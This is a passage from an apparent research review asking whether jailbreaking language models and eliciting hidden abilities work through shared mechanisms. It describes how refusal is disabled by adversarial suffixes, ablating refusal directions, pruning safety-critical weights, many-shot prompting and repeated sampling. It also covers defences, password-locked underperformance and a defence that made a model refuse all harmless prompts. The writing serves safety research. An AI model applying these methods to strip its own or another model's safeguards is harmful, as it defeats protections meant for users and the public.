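| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

This pattern partly matches the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. If a persona sets one trained objective against another, the harm signal should still appear inside the model, but the refusal signal should not. If a request in code falls outside safety training, neither signal should appear. But with only one attack tested per class, the results may reflect those three attacks more than their classes.

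The row for rewriting is puzzling. If the refusal direction controls refusal, a model in which it is active should refuse, yet these attacks succeeded. Other measurements conflict with this row. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six attacks, including the same rewriting method, all weakened the refusal signal in most cases, by up to 83%. Part of the difference may arise because they averaged the signal over layers, whereas Chua and colleagues focused on layers where the two directions are most distinct. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked drop in the refusal signal under jailbreak prompts.

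Arditi and colleagues studied how an adversarial suffix affects a model's internal refusal signal. Such a suffix is a string of mostly meaningless text that an optimiser finds and an attacker adds to a request. In the small model Qwen 1.8B, the suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless prompt, while random text of the same length left it high. The suffix also shifted the focus of the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the signal, so that they drew on the suffix instead of the harmful instruction. The analysis covers only one suffix in one model.

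Chua and colleagues then trained their models to make the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. The average score on five tests of ability and helpfulness barely changed, from 0.668 to 0.670 on Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 on Qwen. Refusal can therefore become stronger, as well as weaker, with little effect on ability. The training helped least against requests hidden in code, where success on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%, because those prompts activate neither signal and so leave little for the training to strengthen.

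After training with RepBend, a rival defence in the same comparison, Qwen refused every request in two sets of harmless prompts that can provoke needless refusals. Its score on a test of following written instructions fell from 0.536 to 0.004, but its scores changed little on MMLU (0.764 to 0.763) and maths (0.808 to 0.796). Stable MMLU and maths scores are thus good evidence that a model has kept its knowledge, but little evidence of how it will respond to an ordinary request.

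### Whether all jailbreaks have one cause

If every jailbreak worked by the same internal change, a detector trained on some attacks should recognise the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 attempts, built from 300 harmful prompts and 35 kinds of attack, on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

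The probes were above 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two on kinds of attack included in their training data. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training, one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70% on average, and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. They concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but they do not rule out a universal feature that their probes could not find.

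Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing activations instead of classifying them. For each kind of jailbreak, they compared activations at the end of the instruction for the same harmful requests with and without the attack, then averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector". The vectors were fairly similar, with most cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it responded to previously successful attacks of the same kind and of other kinds.

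Unlike the probes, the steering vectors transferred well between types of jailbreak. Across four models, subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Even a vector built from meaningless adversarial suffixes worked against attacks written in ordinary language. Subtracting random vectors of the same size reduced success rates only to 57–71%, and some of that reduction came from garbled answers.

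The two results are compatible because probing and steering are different tasks. A probe has to predict which attacks will succeed, and the best clues may be specific to each attack. A steering vector only has to make the model refuse, and subtracting a jailbreak vector may do this by strengthening a general refusal signal, which would stop an attack however it worked. Attacks could then begin in different ways but all leave the refusal signal too weak to stop the model from answering.

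Ball and colleagues examined whether jailbreaks share an effect on the model's harmfulness signal. In most of their models, effective jailbreaks reduced the signal, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how often an attack succeeded. In the *HARC* results, persona framing leaves the signal in place. A loss of harm recognition is therefore unlikely to explain every jailbreak.

### Refusal can have more than one direction

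Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Yet adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The study attributes this to a core of features shared by every kind of refusal, plus others that affect the refusal's style.

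A model with several refusal directions is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. When Coalson and Hong removed one direction from each of four ordinary models, attack success rose sharply. They call such models "fail-open" because the failure of one part leads to compliance. In a fail-closed design, the remaining parts would still produce a refusal.

One training method builds up refusal in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. The method then removes that direction, along with those from all earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without them. The model can do this only by developing a new route to refusal. The training data includes 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and 4,700 harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

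After fail-closed training, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across six attacks and five models. This was 90–97% lower than for the original models. The trained models still complied with an average of 88.5% of harmless requests and kept most of the quality of their answers. Further analysis showed that they had several directions that could each cause refusal independently. Current training methods are therefore the reason one edit can disable refusal so easily, and evaluators can't assume that this will be true of every model. If a model has had fail-closed training, it may still refuse part of a test after one direction is removed, and its score would then understate its ability.

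### Safety and ability in the weights

A model computes new activations for each text it processes, using weights that stay the same from one text to the next. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to find the weights responsible for refusal in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They gave every weight two importance scores. One estimated how much setting the weight to zero would impair the model's usual refusals, and the other estimated how much it would impair answers to ordinary instructions.

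Zeroing the weights that mattered most for refusal destroyed both refusal and ability in the 7B model. Average accuracy on six language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, close to the roughly 0.375 expected from random guessing, given the number of answer options.

Wei, Huang and colleagues then removed only the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions, which were less than 3% of the model's weights. Attack success rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. They describe the model's usefulness as largely unaffected, but an accuracy of 0.5 would mean that it had lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing.

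A variant of the method separated refusal from ordinary tasks more cleanly. It breaks each weight matrix into as many as 4,096 components, called ranks, and removes those that contribute to refusal but are at right angles to the ones used for ordinary tasks. With fewer than 100 ranks removed, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with an adversarial suffix. Accuracy stayed at 0.58.

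Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five Llama and Qwen models, they took the difference between the weights before and after post-training and sorted it into directions, from the largest change to the smallest. If the leading directions were specific to safety, a developer could use them to filter later fine-tuning and block changes that would make the model harmful.

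To test this, they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading directions. This part of the maths update improved maths more than an equal amount of the update along random directions, and the same part of the harmful update increased harmfulness more. The leading directions therefore amplified whatever the model was learning.

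The advantage over random directions could be small. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept three quarters of the directions in Llama 3.2 1B, the harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 with the leading directions and about 3.55 with random ones. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the scores were 1.90 with the leading directions, and 1.92 and 1.83 with two ways of choosing directions at random.

They also ran the test in reverse. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the leading directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability, which fell further than when they removed random directions. No setting removed the harmfulness while preserving maths ability.

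The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wei, Huang and colleagues removed a behaviour that was already in the model, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tried to separate harmful new learning from useful new learning. A model could have components that only refusal depends on, even if no filter can separate harmful updates from useful ones. Both studies also found that the parts of a model that matter most for safety matter for ordinary ability too. Wei, Huang and colleagues found a separate region only after subtracting this overlap, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not do when identifying their leading directions.

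Another experiment in the pruning study is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' result. Wei, Huang and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless instructions. With 100 examples, attack success was 94% with no weights frozen, 94% with 48% frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing the weights that produce refusal therefore did little to stop further training from bypassing it, probably because fine-tuning created new routes around the existing mechanism.

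The disagreement is over Ponkshe and colleagues' broader conclusion that safety has no linear region of its own in either weights or activations. They report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, while Arditi, Zhao and their colleagues found directions that distinguish the two. Both findings can be true if the prompts vary in many ways, such as topic and length, but their averages differ consistently along one direction that accounts for little of the total variation.

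The fine-tuning results favour the view that jailbreaking and elicitation can work by the same routes but overcome different obstacles. Training a model to solve maths problems and training it to comply with harmful requests both work well through the same directions in its weights. But removing refusal with a targeted edit hardly changes how well the model does maths.

### What intact ability says about a shared mechanism

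Removing refusal without losing ability is a single dissociation, and it is strong evidence against any theory in which refusal and problem-solving depend on one quantity and must change together. Since a direct edit to the model can end most refusals with little loss of ability, it also suggests that when a prompt-based jailbreak lowers accuracy, something about the prompt is the cause.

This result is much weaker evidence about whether jailbreaking and elicitation share a mechanism, because nobody knew whether the tested models had any hidden ability to bring out. Gemma 7B scored 32.0% on GSM8K before the edit that removed refusal and 31.3% after it. If the model could solve half of the problems, and removing refusal were a general way to elicit ability, the score should have risen towards 50%. But if 32% was already the best it could do, the score would have stayed the same whichever of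 the three positions is correct.

A more informative test needs a model whose hidden ability is known in advance, such as one that researchers have trained both to refuse and to underperform. They could then test two activation edits, which are narrower than fine-tuning. One would remove the refusal direction, and the other would be the edit that Le and colleagues used to unlock a password-locked model. Random edits of the same size would serve as controls. If refusal and underperformance share a mechanism, each edit should reduce both.

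The harmfulness and refusal directions are almost at right angles in Llama 2, yet adding either one makes the model refuse. Because such different directions can lead to the same behaviour, comparing the angle between the two edits would not be enough to tell whether they have the same effect.

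## Examples in the prompt and the return of suppressed behaviour

Worked examples require only a long prompt, whereas editing activations requires access to a model's internals. Researchers can also plot how quickly ordinary and forbidden behaviours appear as the number of examples grows, which allows a closer comparison of elicitation and jailbreaking than a single score does.

### In-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking

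Suppose a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word. Through in-context learning, a large enough model will usually supply the French word without being told to translate. The effect disappears once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

Early work used only a few examples because models could read only short prompts. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the usual limit was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, but some models could read a million or more a year later. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that many examples, unlike a few, can override biases from pretraining and work about as well as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers.

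Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering requests that the model would normally refuse, then adds a new request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the method on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits.

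The examples need not contain anything relevant to the final answer. When the new request was about deception, examples from all the other harmful categories worked as well as examples about deception, but examples only about discrimination failed. A varied set therefore seems to convey something general, such as that the assistant in this conversation answers everything. The knowledge in the answer must come from the model. Many-shot jailbreaks tend to reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. Anthropic describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

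### The same curve for harmful and harmless tasks

To test this idea, Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of a harmful reply changes with the number of examples, n. Their results fit a power law:

average of −log P = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, so −log P is large when the reply is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is the floor it approaches but cannot go below. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with its intercept set by C and its slope by α.

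For example, let C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, −log P is 8 and the reply has a probability of about 0.03%. With 64 examples, −log P is 1 and the probability is 37%. If safety training doubles C to 16, an attacker needs 256 examples to reach 37% again. If it instead leaves C at 8 and halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096. Raising the intercept means the attack needs more examples, but a flat enough slope would make it impractical.

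Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training changed the intercept but left the slope about the same. They then trained models on harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples and tested them on attacks of up to 30. These models also became less likely to give a harmful reply to a prompt with no examples, but each added example helped the attacker about as much as before.

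In-context learning on six harmless tests of reasoning and knowledge also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues treat this as some evidence of a related mechanism. It is weak evidence on its own, because many unrelated processes follow power laws, as does the success of repeated jailbreak attempts. Agarwal and colleagues add that prediction loss, the kind of quantity these curves plot, is a limited guide to how well a model performs a task after many examples.

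A change that affects both curves in the same way would be better evidence, and model size may be one. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned harmful behaviour from fewer examples and their curves were steeper, and larger models also learn many harmless tasks faster.

Anil and colleagues also showed mathematically that simplified induction heads can produce power laws. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it. Anil and colleagues left open whether real models use these mechanisms for many-shot jailbreaks. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites related evidence that false or harmful examples take effect late in a model's processing, through heads that copy misleading context.

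### Deriving the Bayesian law

A power law describes the curve but does not explain why safety training should move one part of it and not the other. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They treat the model as if it were uncertain which task it is doing, and treat each example as evidence about the task.

Take two tasks. In task S, the assistant behaves in the way that post-training suppressed. In task R, it behaves as its developer intended. The derivation uses these symbols:

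- ρ_S is the prior, the probability of task S before any examples, and ρ_R = 1 − ρ_S is the prior for task R.
- p_S is the probability of one example if the task is S, and p_R is its probability if the task is R.
- n is the number of examples, all of which show behaviour S.

If the examples are independent and identical, the probability of seeing all n of them is p_S^n under task S and p_R^n under task R. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these by its prior and divides by the total. The updated probability of task S, called the posterior, is

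w_S = ρ_S p_S^n / (ρ_S p_S^n + ρ_R p_R^n)

The posterior for task R is w_R = 1 − w_S. The model's next answer is then a weighted mix of what it would do in each task, so the probability that it shows behaviour S again is

w_S p_S + w_R p_R = (ρ_S p_S^(n+1) + ρ_R p_R^(n+1)) / (ρ_S p_S^n + ρ_R p_R^n)

This is the Bayesian law for two tasks. Each additional task adds one term to both the top and bottom of the fraction. Real examples vary in length and in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply n in the exponents by a fitted number that measures how efficiently the model learns from each example.

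Dividing w_S by w_R gives a simpler formula for the odds of the suppressed task:

odds of S = (ρ_S / ρ_R) × (p_S / p_R)^n

Suppose each example is twice as likely under the suppressed task as under the alternative, so each one doubles the odds of the suppressed task. With a prior of 1 in 100, the odds start at 1 to 99 and reach even after about 7 examples, because 2^7 = 128. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, they reach even after about 13. If training cuts the prior a hundredfold, the attacker therefore needs fewer than 7 extra examples.

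The next table applies this to a yes-or-no personality test. The suppressed persona gives a particular answer 80% of the time (p_S = 0.8), and the ordinary assistant gives it 40% of the time (p_R = 0.4).

| Examples | Posterior for S, prior 1 in 100 | Next answer matches S | Posterior for S, prior 1 in 10,000 | Next answer matches S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.4% | 0.01% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 45.6% | 0.2% | 40.1% |
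| 7 | 56.4% | 62.6% | 1.3% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 76.5% | 9.3% | 43.7% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 79.8% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 79.6% |

With the lower prior, a tester who stopped at seven examples would see almost no change and might conclude that the behaviour was gone. By 20 examples, the two models are nearly the same.

Training could also change how much evidence each example provides. If an example were only 1.1 times as likely under the suppressed task as under the other, a prior of 1 in 100 would need about 48 examples to reach even odds, compared with 7 before. If it were equally likely under both, no number of examples would change the odds. A safety method that lowers only the prior is therefore much easier to overcome than one that also makes examples less informative.

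### What post-training changed

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they trained from scratch on synthetic text from five random processes. Each process supplied an equal share of the text, so the correct prior for each was one fifth. The priors they recovered by fitting the law to the models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, which suggests that a fitted prior can reflect each process's share of the training text.

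They then fine-tuned these models on text from only one of the five processes, the equivalent of teaching a model one approved behaviour. A little fine-tuning sharply shifted the prior towards the favoured process but left the models' knowledge of the other four largely unchanged. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift their priors.

Preference training, by contrast, changed the models' knowledge of all five processes and even lowered the probabilities they gave to typical text from the favoured one. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They think the method had these effects because it rewards only this relative likelihood, which can rise while both texts become less likely. As preference training continued, the Bayesian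 law and its rivals all fitted the models' behaviour less well.

Arora and colleagues next tested seven post-trained Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice reasoning tests, three personality tests and a new set of many-shot jailbreaks. For each model and task, they built 50 prompts, each with as many examples as would fit, and fitted the law to the probability of the expected answer after each example.

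Arora and colleagues also compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, with the Instruct version, which has also had post-training. Instruct had lower priors for the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that post-training lowered the prior of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from examples. In the raw curves, however, Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base did, except on the jailbreak set, so post-training may have affected harmful learning in some way beyond lowering the prior.

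If the conclusion holds, it supports the view that jailbreaking and elicitation work in some of the same ways. A low prior can keep a model from showing a skill, whether harmless or harmful, and examples in the prompt raise the posterior in the same way for both. It would also explain why a safety-trained model can pass a test that includes few or no examples but fail one that includes hundreds.

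### How far the law can be trusted

Other formulas fit the curves about as well as the Bayesian law. On the seven large models, the average error, as a fraction of the average probability being predicted, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two versions of the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian law was. A logistic curve has no prior, so the Bayesian law's good fit cannot show that a model has one. Arora and colleagues accept this, and say only that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how models behave.

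The Bayesian law did better at prediction on the small synthetic models. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve, the law's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. This advantage depended on a simplification that reduces the number of values to estimate. Without it, the Bayesian law's error was 0.182, the highest of any formula tested.

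The assumption of identical examples matters more for the worked example. It implies that the hundredth example is as informative as the first, whereas real examples overlap and the later ones may add less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with a modified law:

log odds of S = b + a m + γ n^(1−β)

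Here b is the log of the prior odds and γ is the evidence from the first example. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks. The term a m is the effect of activation steering, where m is the strength of the edit and a is the effect per unit of strength. With no steering and β = 0, the formula is the logarithm of the simple odds formula.

If β is 0.5 and the first example still doubles the odds, a prior of 1 in 100 needs about 44 examples to reach even odds, and a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs about 177. Cutting the prior a hundredfold therefore means the attacker needs around 130 extra examples, compared with fewer than 7 under the simple law. The behaviour still returns eventually, but lowering the prior might be enough protection for a model with a short context window.

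Bigelow and colleagues tested the modified law on five personas that Llama 3.1 8B rarely adopts. They fitted it to the model's answers at some steering strengths, and its predictions at other strengths correlated with the actual answers at 0.98 on average. The law also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. They found similar results on a harmless task, learning scrambled labels for the mood of financial news. The same form of equation therefore describes both suppressed behaviour and ordinary learning, with examples and activation edits as two ways to change the same odds. The evidence is limited to tasks with a few fixed answers, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model.

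Long prompts can also weaken refusals without teaching the model anything harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text, and then asked one of 50 harmful questions. Success depended mainly on prompt length. On Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better. Meaningless text also worked, though it can't be evidence that the assistant answers every question, as harmless answers might be.

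These prompts also opened with an instruction meant to encourage harmful answers. With a harmless instruction, the models resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened an existing jailbreak by interfering with refusal, rather than acting as a jailbreak itself. As the Bayesian account predicts, harmful examples made the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers, and harmless examples did not. In the Instruct version, harmful examples had less effect than in Base, and harmless examples had more. So not every long-prompt attack on a post-trained model works through in-context learning.

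### Defences and ordinary in-context learning

Anil and colleagues warned that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning might be the same process in every respect, in which case a defence could not weaken one without weakening the other. The best defence in their 2024 tests added written warnings before and after the user's text, which cut the success rate of one attack with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals before the attack lowered it only to 54%. They did not measure how the warnings affected performance on harmless tasks.

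In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included normal conversations, number sequences to continue, and many-shot attacks that ended in a suitable reply. Some of the attacks imitated the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, as an attacker might do if the service removed the real ones.

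At the greatest length tested, the share of replies that an AI judge considered appropriate rose on four sets of attacks, from 56% to 98%, 71% to 99%, 79% to 96% and 4% to 100%. The slope also became flatter, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. On three of the sets, extra examples no longer made a harmful reply more likely. On the fourth they still did, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, which would take about four times as many tokens as they allowed the model to read.

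They tested ordinary in-context learning with a puzzle the model could solve only from examples. Each example paired a row of ones and zeros with a row of the words "odd" and "even", without instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests, although AI judges preferred the original model's style in long, ordinary conversations.

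A model can stop learning harmful behaviour from examples and still learn a new task from them. This single dissociation counts against the two kinds of learning being fully identical, but it doesn't show that they use separate mechanisms. In the Bayesian account, the fine-tuning could have changed what harmful examples are evidence for, so that a long run of them would now suggest an attack, and the right response to an attack is to refuse. The model would still update on examples in the same way but reach a different conclusion.

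Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, defend a model without training it by adding one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final question. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The rate stayed at or below 4.2% in both models with up to 256 harmful examples. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-document reading fell only from 33.9 to 33.6. None of these tests is designed to measure how well a model learns a new task from examples, so the result is weaker evidence of a dissociation than the odd-and-even puzzle.

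The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal example came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle, and 4.2% when it came at the end. The simple Bayesian law can't explain this difference, because it multiplies the evidence from all the examples and their order doesn't affect the result. A model that gives more weight to recent text would fit better, and would also explain why the refusals that Anil and colleagues placed before an attack had so little effect.

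Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that including examples in the prompt has nearly the same effect on a model as briefly fine-tuning it on them. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt for a fixed harmful request. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the activation moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that typical of harmless ones. However, their mathematical argument holds only as an approximation for small changes, and the Bayesian account would also predict a steady shift. The shift also does not show that the model no longer recognised the request as harmful, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt mainly reflect refusal.

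The fine-tuning and Bayesian accounts both apply to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so choosing between them does not decide whether jailbreaking is elicitation. A better control in the defence experiments would help more, because the odd-and-even puzzle differs from the attacks both in being harmless and in never having been suppressed by post-training. Two of the personas that Bigelow and colleagues used, which express moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, are suppressed but not necessarily harmful. If the fine-tuned model could still pick up those personas from examples, the defence would be specific to harmful behaviour. If it could not, the defence would have blocked the return of suppressed behaviour in general, and an evaluator who relied on examples to find hidden abilities could miss them in a model trained this way.

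## Repeated attempts, rare behaviour and the same success curve

The simplest way to get different behaviour from a model is to ask it the same thing again. A model that refused a request 99 times may answer it the next time, and one that usually gets a maths problem wrong may occasionally get it right. In both cases, success grows with the number of attempts along a curve of the same shape. This shared shape has a simpler explanation than a mechanism common to jailbreaking and elicitation.

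### Two curves of the same shape

For a single item, such as a maths problem or a harmful request, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Jailbreak researchers call the same quantity ASR@k, where ASR stands for attack success rate. The score on a test is the average over its items.

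Evaluators rarely know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw several answers to each item, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, 196 of the 252 possible groups of five contain a correct answer, so the estimated pass@5 is about 78%. This method needs at least k answers per item, so evaluators have to extrapolate when k is very large (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*).

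Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, compared two sets of results from 2024. Brown and colleagues had given the Pythia family of models repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. Hughes and colleagues had made repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, using models that included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Both groups found approximately the same relationship:

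−log(average success) = a k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the test. If b is 0.5, quadrupling the attempts halves the left-hand side. This is a power law, like the many-shot curves, but k counts separate attempts rather than examples in one prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the result is odd. On any one item, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, and an exponential eventually falls much faster than any power law. In both sets of results, they found that failure rates on individual items did fall exponentially and that the power law appeared only in the average across items.

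### How a spread of difficulty makes a power law

The table shows the chance of at least one success for each of three items, with p of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts | p = 1 in 10 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | Average | −log(average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3.4% | 3.39 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 22% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% | 1.01 |
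| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Each item goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success within about two rows, but the three items do so at different numbers of attempts, so the average climbs slowly across all three changes. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase reduces the value in the last column by a third to two fifths, which is roughly a power law with b around 0.2. A real test with many items of every difficulty gives a smoother curve.

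Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the hardest items. Suppose that for small p, the density of items (how many there are at each value of p) is close to C p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k,

−log(average success) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate is about

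∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp

Substituting z = kp gives C k^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz, where the integral is Γ(b). When failures are rare, the negative log of the success rate is almost equal to the failure rate, which yields the formula. As a check, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C and b are both 1 and the formula predicts a failure rate of 1/k, compared with the exact rate of 1/(k + 1).

A smaller b means that more items have success rates near zero and that progress is slower. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law must come from a distribution with this kind of tail.

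One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the power law because its average success rose faster. Hughes and colleagues had succeeded on every request within their budget of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible items to slow the average down. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general rule: if very hard items are scarce enough, failure falls faster than any power of k. The last row of the table shows a similar steep drop in failure, after attempts have succeeded on even the hardest item.

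Because only the hardest items matter at large k, Kazdan and colleagues make most of their attempts on those items. They estimate the distribution of p directly instead of fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve, where terms that later become negligible can still dominate. Their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per item than those of earlier methods. They assume that every attempt at an item has the same p, so their method doesn't cover anyone who revises a prompt after it fails.

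### Why the shape is no evidence of a shared mechanism

Trying random codes on three combination locks of one, three and five digits would give the same numbers as the three items in the table, because the chances of opening them on each try are 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. This match would not show that the locks work like a language model. Any collection of independent trials with a wide enough spread of difficulty gives such a curve, so even an identical exponent in maths and jailbreaking would show only that the two tests had similar proportions of very hard items.

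The curve also doesn't show why p is low. Suppose a model refuses one question 99 times in 100 but is right 90% of the time when it answers, so p is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%. It always attempts a second question but is right only 0.9% of the time. The two questions have the same pass@k for every k. Removing refusal without affecting accuracy would raise p to 90% for the first question and leave it at 0.9% for the second.

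An intervention of this kind could help show whether jailbreaking and elicitation share a mechanism, which the curves alone cannot do. Researchers would measure p for each item in a set of maths problems and a set of harmful requests, apply one change to the model, and measure p again. If the mechanism is shared, a change that raises p for rarely solved problems should also raise it for rarely answered requests, and the increases should occur in the items that the mechanism is supposed to hold back. The two sets would need similar starting values of p, and a random change of the same size would serve as a control, because making the output more random can raise many small probabilities at once.

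Repeated sampling shows that post-training leaves many forbidden answers possible. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

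These figures depend on an AI judge, and more attempts give it more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that jailbreak success follows a fixed power law at all, and proposes a physical picture of what happens in each attempt. The model sits in a safe state, like a particle in a trap, and a jailbreak succeeds when random sampling carries it over a barrier. Each attempt uses a slightly different random variation of the request, and its chance of success is

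p = e^(−α − η/T)

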